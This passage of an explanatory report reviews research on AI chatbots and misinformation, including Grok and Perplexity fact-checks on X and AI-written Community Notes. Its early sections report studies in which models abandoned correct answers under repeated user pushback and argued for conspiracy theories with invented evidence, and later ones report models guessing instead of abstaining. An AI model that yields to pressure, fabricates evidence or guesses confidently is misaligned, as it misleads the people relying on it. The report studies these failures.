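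The Chinese chatbot also made parents slightly better at recognising false rumours about the vaccine. Their average score rose from 2.5 to 2.7 out of 4, while the other group's stayed at 2.4. This gain seems unlikely to explain the rise in bookings. The trial did not compare the chatbot with a leaflet with the same practical information, so a cheaper method might have worked too.

### Climate sceptics and users who push back

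On climate change, there is more evidence about whom people trust than about whether a chatbot changes their minds. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Dandan Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible they found the claims and the answers depended mainly on their own characteristics. Ratings were higher among younger people and among those who already accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change and were familiar with ChatGPT. Convinced sceptics may therefore be the hardest group for such a chatbot to reach.

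A sceptic may also keep arguing until the chatbot agrees. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test that repeatedly presented seven models with the same false statement. They affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of replies, depending on the model, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

A November 2026 report from UNESCO and University College London found a similar weakness on climate questions. When researchers repeatedly challenged correct answers from fifteen models, every model eventually accepted incorrect views, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026). This is compatible with the low rates for some models in the other test, because a model that only rarely accepted incorrect views would still be counted.

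DebunkBot's success is weak evidence about what happens when a sceptic argues with a general-purpose chatbot, because DebunkBot had instructions to argue against the user's theory and general-purpose chatbots usually don't.

### Persuading people of false claims

A chatbot can also argue for a false claim. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model argued for or against it, and the participant then rated it again. After each misleading conversation, the researchers told the participant about the deception and had a model correct the false claims.

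The first three experiments used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the standard GPT-4o, and the standard GPT-4o instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of claims that automated fact-checking rated false when the model argued for the theory.

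| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in a theory as at lowering it, and its standard safeguards made little difference. People in the first experiment also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as slightly stronger than those of the chatbot that argued against the theory, so readers can't rely on noticing when a chatbot is misleading them.

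One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for this, and fell to 10% after the correction.

Corrections also worked well on average. In the first experiment, they lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But participants received the correction immediately, from researchers who admitted that the chatbot had misled them. Someone who uses a misleading chatbot elsewhere may never see a correction.

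### What an instruction to be accurate can prevent

The accuracy instruction cut the rise in belief by roughly two thirds but barely changed the effect of arguing against theories. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief only 64% as much as the standard version did.

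The conversations remained somewhat persuasive because true statements can mislead, as the headline about vaccinated people and COVID deaths did. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations with the accuracy instruction, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points.

The instruction also protects people only if the chatbot's operator includes it. Safeguards in the model itself could help more. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It mostly argued against the theory instead, and average belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three models argued for it as instructed in 88% to 97% of cases.

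The results for sharing were more favourable to the truth. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. The proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the model argued against it, and did not rise significantly with any model that argued for it. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. However, nobody actually published the posts.

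### Help in the moment without lasting skill

A conversation can correct one belief without making a person better at judging the next claim. Rani and colleagues examined this in a study first released in October 2025. Participants attended sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session they judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with web search and used instructions adapted from DebunkBot's.

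Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But when people judged the new items without help, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of that decline came from fake items, while people recognised real news about as well as before.

The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so the decline doesn't prove that the chatbot made people worse at judging news. Boredom, tiredness or harder items in later sessions could also explain it. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that at least part of the larger decline was a temporary effect of the session. The study better supports the finding that four weeks of practice with the chatbot produced no measurable improvement.

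The sample was also small, with 67 people left of the 105 who began the study, after 28 dropped out and the team excluded 10 for failing attention checks. The items were general news, half of them AI-generated fakes, so the result may not apply to scientific claims. The researchers had also removed the six of 55 items that the chatbot misjudged before the study began, so the immediate gain depended on a reliable chatbot.

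A chatbot that asks questions might teach more than one that supplies answers. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes before they received help, while people whose chatbot gave the answer at the start tended to be worse. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis of many conversational strategies, and the cause could run the other way, since a chatbot may explain more to people who are struggling. During the conversations, guiding questions were weakly associated with slightly lower accuracy on fakes. A teacher might accept lower accuracy during a conversation if it helped students learn, but a reader who wants to know whether one claim is true probably would not.

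## Grok and Perplexity on X: readers who ask a chatbot

Someone who doubts a post on X can reply "@grok is this true?" Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, then replies publicly. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar account. People can ask either bot to check any claim.

### What happens after someone tags a bot

Grok replies quickly, but users often ask it to check a post hours after the post appears. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, its first months as an account that users could tag. Half of the requests to verify something came more than six hours after the original post, when many people would already have seen it. Grok typically replied within three minutes. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found a median reply time of 59 seconds in early 2026.

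The replies are public, but few people see them. The median reply in 2025 had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so a wrong answer usually misleads only the person who asked and perhaps a few others. The small audience also means that a correct answer does little to warn everyone else who saw the post.

Most answers also give readers little to check. Wack and Warren used an LLM to sort Grok's answers to about 30,000 requests from January and February 2026. Only 30% named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% gave a verdict without any evidence. An editor given one of these vague answers would have to redo the search.

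### What people ask about

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mainly concerned politics, economics and current events. The study's September 2026 revision lowers the count to 1,555,275. Bobek and colleagues classed 17.8% of requests to Grok as verification, but they included all languages and used an LLM to judge what each user wanted, so their figure is not directly comparable with the 7.6%.

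A small share of the posts that users question are about health or science. Wack and Warren sorted 29,294 questioned posts by keyword and found 723 on health and medicine and 322 on science, climate and the environment, together 3.6% of the total. The keywords left 41% of the posts unclassified, and the share among the rest was 6.1%. If the same range applied to Renault and colleagues' revised total, users sent the bots roughly 55,000 to 95,000 requests on these subjects in 2025.

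The posts that people question are often true, at least by Grok's ratings. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. The share was 49.6% for health and 58.3% for science and climate. In a large collection of professional fact-checks, only 8% of the claims were rated true.

If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, it confirms true claims, which professional fact-checkers seldom do. That could matter a great deal, because most of the benefit of human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' headline experiment came from confirming true headlines. Few readers would have found help elsewhere on X, since only 3.3% of the posts they asked about displayed a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate.

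The questions can also help editors. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, publicly tracks the posts that users most often ask Grok about. It treats a large number of questions as a good sign that a post could contain viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. Wack and Warren's figures suggest that editors should use such a list to decide what to check, without assuming that the posts on it are false.

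### How often the bots agree with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues compared the two bots on posts that both had rated. They also compared each bot with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

| Who is compared | Share of verdicts that agree |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% |

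One bot answered "true" and the other "false" on 13.6% of the posts that both rated. If such a post made a claim with a single correct answer, at least one bot was wrong. The bots disagreed less sharply on a further third of the posts, for example when one verdict was definite and the other mixed.

Grok matched the fact-checkers on 54.5% of posts, but it may have been right on some of the others, because fact-checkers also make mistakes. Suppose each post has one right answer out of three possible verdicts, and two fact-checkers each find it 78.5% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated and fall evenly on the two wrong verdicts, they will agree on about 64% of posts. A bot that is right 65% of the time would match either of them on about 55%, close to Grok's figure. A bot that is always right would match either of them on only 78.5%.

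In this example, the bot is wrong about 35% of the posts, fewer than a reader might expect from the agreement figure. But its accuracy is 13.5 points below that of the fact-checkers, while the gap in agreement is only about 9 points. In practice, mistakes are also probably related, since people and bots may rely on the same misleading source.

Professional fact-checkers can be wrong even about simple facts. In November 2025 PolitiFact reported that Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, misled readers by stating that physics is traditionally the first award presented at the Nobel ceremony. The statement was correct, and PolitiFact (2025) removed its criticism in December. Caulfield, in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, calls this "the Nobel Prize hallucination that wasn't". A test that used the original fact-check as its answer key would have marked a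 model wrong for giving the correct answer.

In the revised version of Renault's study, the gap between Grok-3 and professional fact-checkers nearly disappears. Three fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. A fairer test of whether a verdict is wrong would use only the posts on which all the fact-checkers agree.

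Renault and colleagues also tested Grok on the earlier sample of 100 posts through its API, which lets other software use the model directly. The API versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The way a company sets up a public bot may therefore make it less accurate than the underlying model, and a newsroom that builds its own tool could get better answers from the same company than a reader on X.

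Asking both bots gives some protection against wrong answers. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge 600 cases that Grok had already answered. When the Perplexity model could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These rates are much higher than the 52.6% in the table, partly because they exclude Grok's mixed verdicts.

But two bots can agree because they draw on the same pages. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, audited six chatbots' answers about current news and found that they cited English Wikipedia more than any other source. According to Glauser, an early version of Renault's study found that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had judged misleading.

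### How readers respond when they know the bot

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a bot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their political party when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

He and colleagues found that a chatbot's political slant made little difference to how well it corrected false headlines. Their participants saw a list of the news outlets each chatbot would use, but the chatbots did not have well-known names. Perhaps people react more to the name Grok, which they may associate with Musk, than to a slant in the answer. A platform could reduce the partisan split by hiding the name, but readers would then lose a clue to how reliable the answer is.

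X users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Since the bots sometimes contradict each other, supporters of the two parties could receive opposite answers about the same post. Both groups were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often.

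Most of the requests in the study were about politics and current affairs. The partisan response might be weaker for a claim about vitamin D, but it could be just as strong for one about vaccines or climate change.

### Breaking news and fake pictures

From February 2026, the charity Full Fact tested chatbots on claims it was about to debunk. Before publishing each article, its reporters asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three of Google's Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months but not the total number of answers it had collected, so the results don't give an error rate.

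Most of the errors involved pictures and videos, and the ones closest to science were about space. Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models accepted an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photo from the Artemis II mission to the Moon. ChatGPT and two Gemini models also accepted a fake picture of a lunar crater with the Earth in the background.

Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its article. Several models now gave correct answers, often citing the article, but two Gemini models still described the fake Artemis picture as real. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but wrongly said he was not the mayor. The corrections show how much a chatbot can depend on a person having already checked a claim, which is a problem in the first hours after a false claim appears.

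Two of the companies objected to the test. OpenAI said that using the API did not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that the questions contained links to posts instead of the pictures. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, though Gemini 3.1 Pro, from its most recent generation at the time, had made several of the errors. Google also said that when it retested the same claims on its website, the answers consistently debunked them. Full Fact's articles were online by the time of the retest, which probably made it easier.

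DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from June 2025 and found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts from Grok. DFRLab is part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

### When an answer claims more than the study found

A chatbot can also cite a real study but exaggerate its findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs for conclusions broader than those in the original scientific texts.

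For example, a trial may report that a drug reduced pain in 80 women over six weeks. The summary "the drug reduces pain" leaves out who was studied and for how long, so it presents a result about one group as a general fact. Its wording comes from the paper, so a reader who sees only the summary has no reason to suspect a problem.

Most of the models overgeneralised even when the researchers asked them to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Compared directly with human-written summaries, LLM summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. If 10% of the human summaries had this fault, for instance, about 35% of the LLM summaries would.

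The newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones. Companies have since replaced all of them, so the percentages may not describe current chatbots. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that each new model will be more careful about the limits of a study. A claim checker that works from an LLM's summary could also wrongly accept an overly broad claim because the summary is equally broad.

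Chatbots can also give poor answers to direct questions about health. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026) describes an audit of five chatbots on subjects where misinformation is common. The researchers suggest that the answers are poor partly because chatbots mostly draw on publicly available papers, which make up only 30% to 50% of published studies.

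Ordinary users probably get such answers less often than the audit suggests. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* points out that some of the audit's questions were designed to push the chatbots towards bad advice. But people on X also ask leading questions, and many of them have just read a misleading post.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

A chatbot can decline to answer a question instead of guessing, but between August 2024 and August 2025 leading chatbots almost stopped declining questions about false claims in the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that the share of questions ten chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero, while the share of tests in which they repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

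The chatbots therefore gave more good answers as well as more bad ones, with the share of good answers rising from 51% to 65%. But when a chatbot did answer, the risk that it repeated the false claim rose from 26% to 35%. Readers who would have looked elsewhere if they got no answer were worse off.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing more directly. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions, and the firm's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of a model's failures to answer correctly in which it guessed. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

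Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the model with a 59% rate gives about 12 wrong answers and abstains on 8, while the model with a 4% rate gives about one wrong answer and abstains on 19. About 13% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 1% of the second's.

A low rate alone doesn't make a model a good checker, because a model that declined every question would score zero. The test also doesn't measure whether a model reads a study correctly. But the results for Gemini 4 show that a leading model can abstain on most of the questions it can't answer, so LLMs can avoid frequent guessing.

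The headline experiments with ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-5.1 suggest that newer models have also become better at rejecting false claims, especially when they can search the web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign governments. The AI summaries above search results did less well but also rejected most of the stories.

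Chatbots remain weak on questions that depend on recent changes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current. Several also described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, the same kind of error as generalizing a study's result beyond its participants.

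## AI-written Community Notes: human raters decide what is shown

X began Community Notes in January 2021 and admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Human volunteers still rate each proposed correction, and their ratings determine which ones X displays under the post for every reader. By contrast, when Grok replies to a question about a post, nobody checks the reply first and few people see it.

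YouTube, Meta and TikTok have started systems similar to Community Notes, according to *Trust the crowd*. The paper found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduce confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones.

### From a flagged post to a visible note

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how AI writers fit into the system. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, so they are assessing their own product. A note goes through four steps:

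1. Users flag a post by requesting a note. X also counts other signs of doubt, such as replies asking "@grok is this true?"
2. A person or an AI writer proposes a short note with a source. People can write about any post at any time, while AI writers choose from lists of flagged posts. X tells raters which notes come from AI.
3. Volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to *Readable and neutral?*, newcomers must rate other people's notes before they can write their own.
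4. An algorithm scores the note. X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful.

An AI writer has to pass a test based on its 50 most recent notes before volunteers see its work. At least 95% of the notes need working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. Another model predicts whether raters will like the notes, but no part of the test checks whether the notes are true.

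After that, the ratings determine how many notes the AI writer can publish each day. Its "hit rate" is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

### How the scoring works

Until February 2022 X used a majority rule and showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. One political camp could therefore push a note through if enough of its members rated it. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, give the formula that replaced this rule:

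predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The software looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. It estimates viewpoints only from patterns of agreement, but in practice the estimates closely match political left and right.

The last term accounts for ratings that reflect a shared viewpoint, so those ratings don't raise the note's helpfulness score. X shows a note if that score is at least 0.40 and marks it "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. Notes in between stay labeled "needs more ratings".

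Suppose two notes each have 100 ratings, and each rating is either "helpful" or "not helpful". The overall mean is 0.4, every rater's leniency is 0, and viewpoint is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 45 of 50 | 90 of 90 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 40 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| All raters who found it helpful | 85% | 92% |
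| Note's viewpoint | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Shown under the majority rule | Yes | Yes |
| Shown under the new rule | Yes | No |

For Note B, the formula predicts a rating of 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.4) = 1.0 from the left and 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.4) = 0.2 from the right. Both predictions match the actual ratings. The note has more support overall, but the software attributes much of it to the raters' politics.

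The formula has no term for accuracy, so Note B could be the more accurate of the two. This matters for subjects such as vaccines, where one side may reject a correct note. Bertani and colleagues cite research suggesting that polarising posts are less likely to get a note that both sides accept.

### A field test of AI notes

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search the web and X for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The model rejected 29.0% of the posts because readers were unlikely to see them as misleading, and 6.9% for lack of evidence.

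The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes from 42,521 raters.

On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI notes better ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. In Li and Bakker's main model, the advantage disappears for raters far enough to the right.

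When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave the two notes equal ratings 71.0% of the time. They rated the AI note higher in 15.8% of these comparisons and the human note higher in 13.2%.

In an exploratory comparison by topic, AI notes had an advantage on posts about health and medicine, and on posts about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Li and Bakker suggest that these subjects suit an AI writer because good sources are plentiful. They found little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which often require special detection tools.

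Raters can also choose tags to explain their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than they did human notes (58% against 51%). Among raters with criticisms, fewer called the AI notes argumentative or biased (15% against 22%), but more said that the post didn't need a note (37% against 26%). The AI writer had often taken a joke or an opinion literally.

### Why X showed fewer of the AI notes

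The AI notes had better ratings, but only 13.07% of them appeared on X, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Most of the others had no verdict, and only 1.12% of the AI notes and 4.13% of the human notes ended up as "not helpful".

The later submission of AI notes probably explains much of the gap. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI notes. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings and are displayed more prominently. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

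A note with fewer ratings scores lower, because the software pulls every helpfulness score towards zero until there are enough ratings to outweigh the pull. Suppose the pull is equivalent to five extra ratings of zero, and the real ratings alone would give a note 0.45. With 51 ratings, the note scores 0.45 × 51/56 = 0.41 and appears, but with 22 it scores 0.45 × 22/27 = 0.37 and stays hidden.

To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. Because this left only 13,721 ratings for 1,674 notes, few notes reached 0.40. The shares were 2.40% for AI notes and 1.89% for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that raters liked the AI notes better, but doesn't prove that X would have shown more of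 them if they had arrived earlier.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. From February to May 2026, 14.1% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human notes. De and Slaughter's figures cover notes on all kinds of posts, whereas the human notes in Li and Bakker's study were all on posts that many users had flagged, which probably made those notes more likely to attract ratings.

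### Whether helpful notes are accurate

In Li and Bakker's test, raters who had criticisms called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% against 22.6%), so the AI notes' advantage seems to come more from their sources and tone than from greater accuracy.

The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA. Its reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, checked a random sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They judged 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% (about one note) inaccurate.

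This is a strong result, but it covers notes from December 2022 to December 2023, before AI writers joined. One of the researchers says in UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* that the notes typically addressed "obvious misinformation". Notes on subtler claims, such as one that exaggerates a real study, could be less accurate.

A later study, *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), had less favourable results. It examined 634 health notes that raters had found helpful. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each note's source was relevant and whether the note represented it faithfully. Of the notes, 75% passed both checks, 11% cited an irrelevant source, and the other 14% misrepresented their source.

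One of the failed notes was on a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The note cited an association page about heart disease that didn't mention COVID-19 vaccines.

The two studies can both be right because the JAMA reviewers judged whether notes were accurate, while Wu and colleagues judged whether notes matched their sources. A note can be accurate even if the source it links to doesn't support it. SIDE looks for the same problem in Wikipedia's citations.

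The 75% also depends on an AI judge. Two experts reviewed the 89 notes that GPT-4.1 flagged as misrepresenting their sources, and agreed on what had gone wrong in each. Some notes made claims that the source didn't support, while others distorted its facts or drew overly broad conclusions.

Even so, notes that raters approve are more likely to match their sources than notes they find unhelpful. Of 634 health notes that raters had found unhelpful, only 44% passed the two checks. An editor should still open the link in an approved note.

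Raters also sometimes object to good sources. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) gives examples of notes that raters tagged as having missing or unreliable sources, even though the notes linked to fact-checking sites. One was a note that mRNA vaccines do not cause cancer, with a link to FactCheck.org. A study of visible notes would miss any accurate notes that such ratings keep hidden.

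AI may be able to improve the match between notes and sources. When OpenAI's o3 model searched for its own evidence on the posts with helpful human notes, 94% of its notes passed GPT-4.1's checks. GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model and may have favoured o3's writing, but human judges also preferred o3's notes in 87 of 100 comparisons.

### Most notes arrive too late

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) compared posts with a visible note to similar posts without one. Notes reduced further reposts by 61.2% on average. The effect was smaller for posts about health or politics, but still substantial.

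Over a post's whole life, however, notes prevented only 14.9% of reposts. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. Posts with notes took an average of 6.25 hours to receive half of the reposts they got in their first 36 hours. In a simulation where every note appeared two hours after the post, total reposts fell by 52.3%.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 and estimated how each post with a visible note would have spread without it. Notes cut later reposts by 46.1% and total reposts by 11.6%, but the total effect depended heavily on timing:

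| Time from post to visible note | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 0.1% |

Notes reduced total views by only 5.5%, so they limited sharing more than viewing. A very late note may even draw attention to an old post. In the group with the slowest notes, posts gained 13.6% more views after the note appeared than they would have gained without it.

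Writing notes faster removes only part of the delay. In Wu and colleagues' larger collection of health notes, the median wait was 10.4 hours for the first note and another 7.2 hours for the raters' verdict. If an AI wrote a note immediately but rating still took as long, the note would typically appear after the post had received half of its early reposts.

AI writers also have to wait for posts to reach their lists. In June 2026, the median post was about ten hours old when it entered the smallest list, which contains the posts with the most requests for a note. The median post was about three hours old when it entered the largest list, which requires much less evidence of doubt. X opens the largest list only to AI writers with a good record.

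Neither study of reposts included AI notes, because their data end before AI writers joined. AI notes may be less effective because they are harder to read. In Li and Bakker's test, AI notes required a US reading level of about grade 10, compared with grade 7 for human notes. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes in simple language were associated with larger drops in reposts, although they didn't show that the language caused the difference.

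### Getting more from the same raters

The number of notes that X shows each day rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. They credit AI writers with part of this growth, but have no comparison that would separate the writers' effect from the effects of other changes on X.

In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a visible note had only AI notes. Some of those posts would probably have had no note without AI writers. On others, a person may have decided not to write one because an AI note was already there, so the share of posts that had a note only because of AI writers may be below 42%.

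Most of the AI notes come from the Community Writer, which Miller's own team runs. Over four weeks in June, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the visible ones, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. That works out to almost four times as many visible notes per rating as for all other notes.

This efficiency matters because ratings are scarce. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to appear, and 54% of the notes without a verdict have fewer. Wu and colleagues found that 87.9% of health notes never got a verdict.

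The Community Writer asks volunteers for fewer ratings by predicting which posts could get a visible note and discarding weak drafts. It also deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they won't be shown, sometimes after only three ratings. This could remove an accurate note because its first few readers disliked it.

The method also rewards approval more than accuracy. The company trained one of the system's two writing models on what people had found helpful. If about a quarter of the health notes people found helpful don't match their sources, a model that learns from such notes may copy some of their faults. Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings, speed and views, so better results don't guarantee more accurate notes.

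*Needs More Ratings* (2026) instead proposes a new selection rule intended to make good notes more likely to appear, without relying on AI to write more of them.

### Letting raters revise an AI draft

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, in which Grok writes a draft, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may produce a new version. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts.

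Final versions written after feedback scored higher than first drafts, and notes revised more times improved more. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim were associated with some of the largest gains. Suggestions that included a link or another checkable fact were not associated with larger gains, which is another sign that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better-supported note.

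Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, far below the rates for ordinary AI and human notes. One likely reason is that they had fewer raters, with a median of 5 compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second, so each revision needed approval from mostly new raters.

The posts may also have been harder or less popular. About 76.5% of them had no other proposed note, so even a low success rate added some coverage. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from one version to the next and reminding earlier raters to come back.

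### Dependence on a few AI writers

X lets anyone apply to run an AI writer, but few succeed. Miller and colleagues counted 65 accounts that began the entry process, of which 32 went on to publish notes for rating and 19 were still active. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 Indicator article reporting that eight AI bots were writing half of all Community Notes.

This concentration means one fault can affect a large share of the notes. If the Community Writer misread a type of medical study, for example, the same mistake could appear under many posts before raters noticed the pattern. They might not notice it at all if the notes were well written and few people opened the sources.

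The Community Writer also runs on Grok models. When users ask Grok about a post, they help put it on the lists from which the Community Writer chooses. If the Community Writer then writes a note that agrees with Grok's reply, the two are not independent checks.

Outsiders can investigate such problems because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring software. SpaceXAI has also released the Community Writer's code. Li and Bakker used this public data for their test, and De and colleagues used it to study collaborative notes.

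Human writers still cover posts that AI systems miss. In June 2026, 30% of the posts with a visible note had no AI note, not even a deleted one. Miller and colleagues say that people often do well on subjects that change fast or require knowledge of the context. If people stop writing notes because AI systems usually write them first, X could lose coverage of these subjects even as the total number of notes grows.
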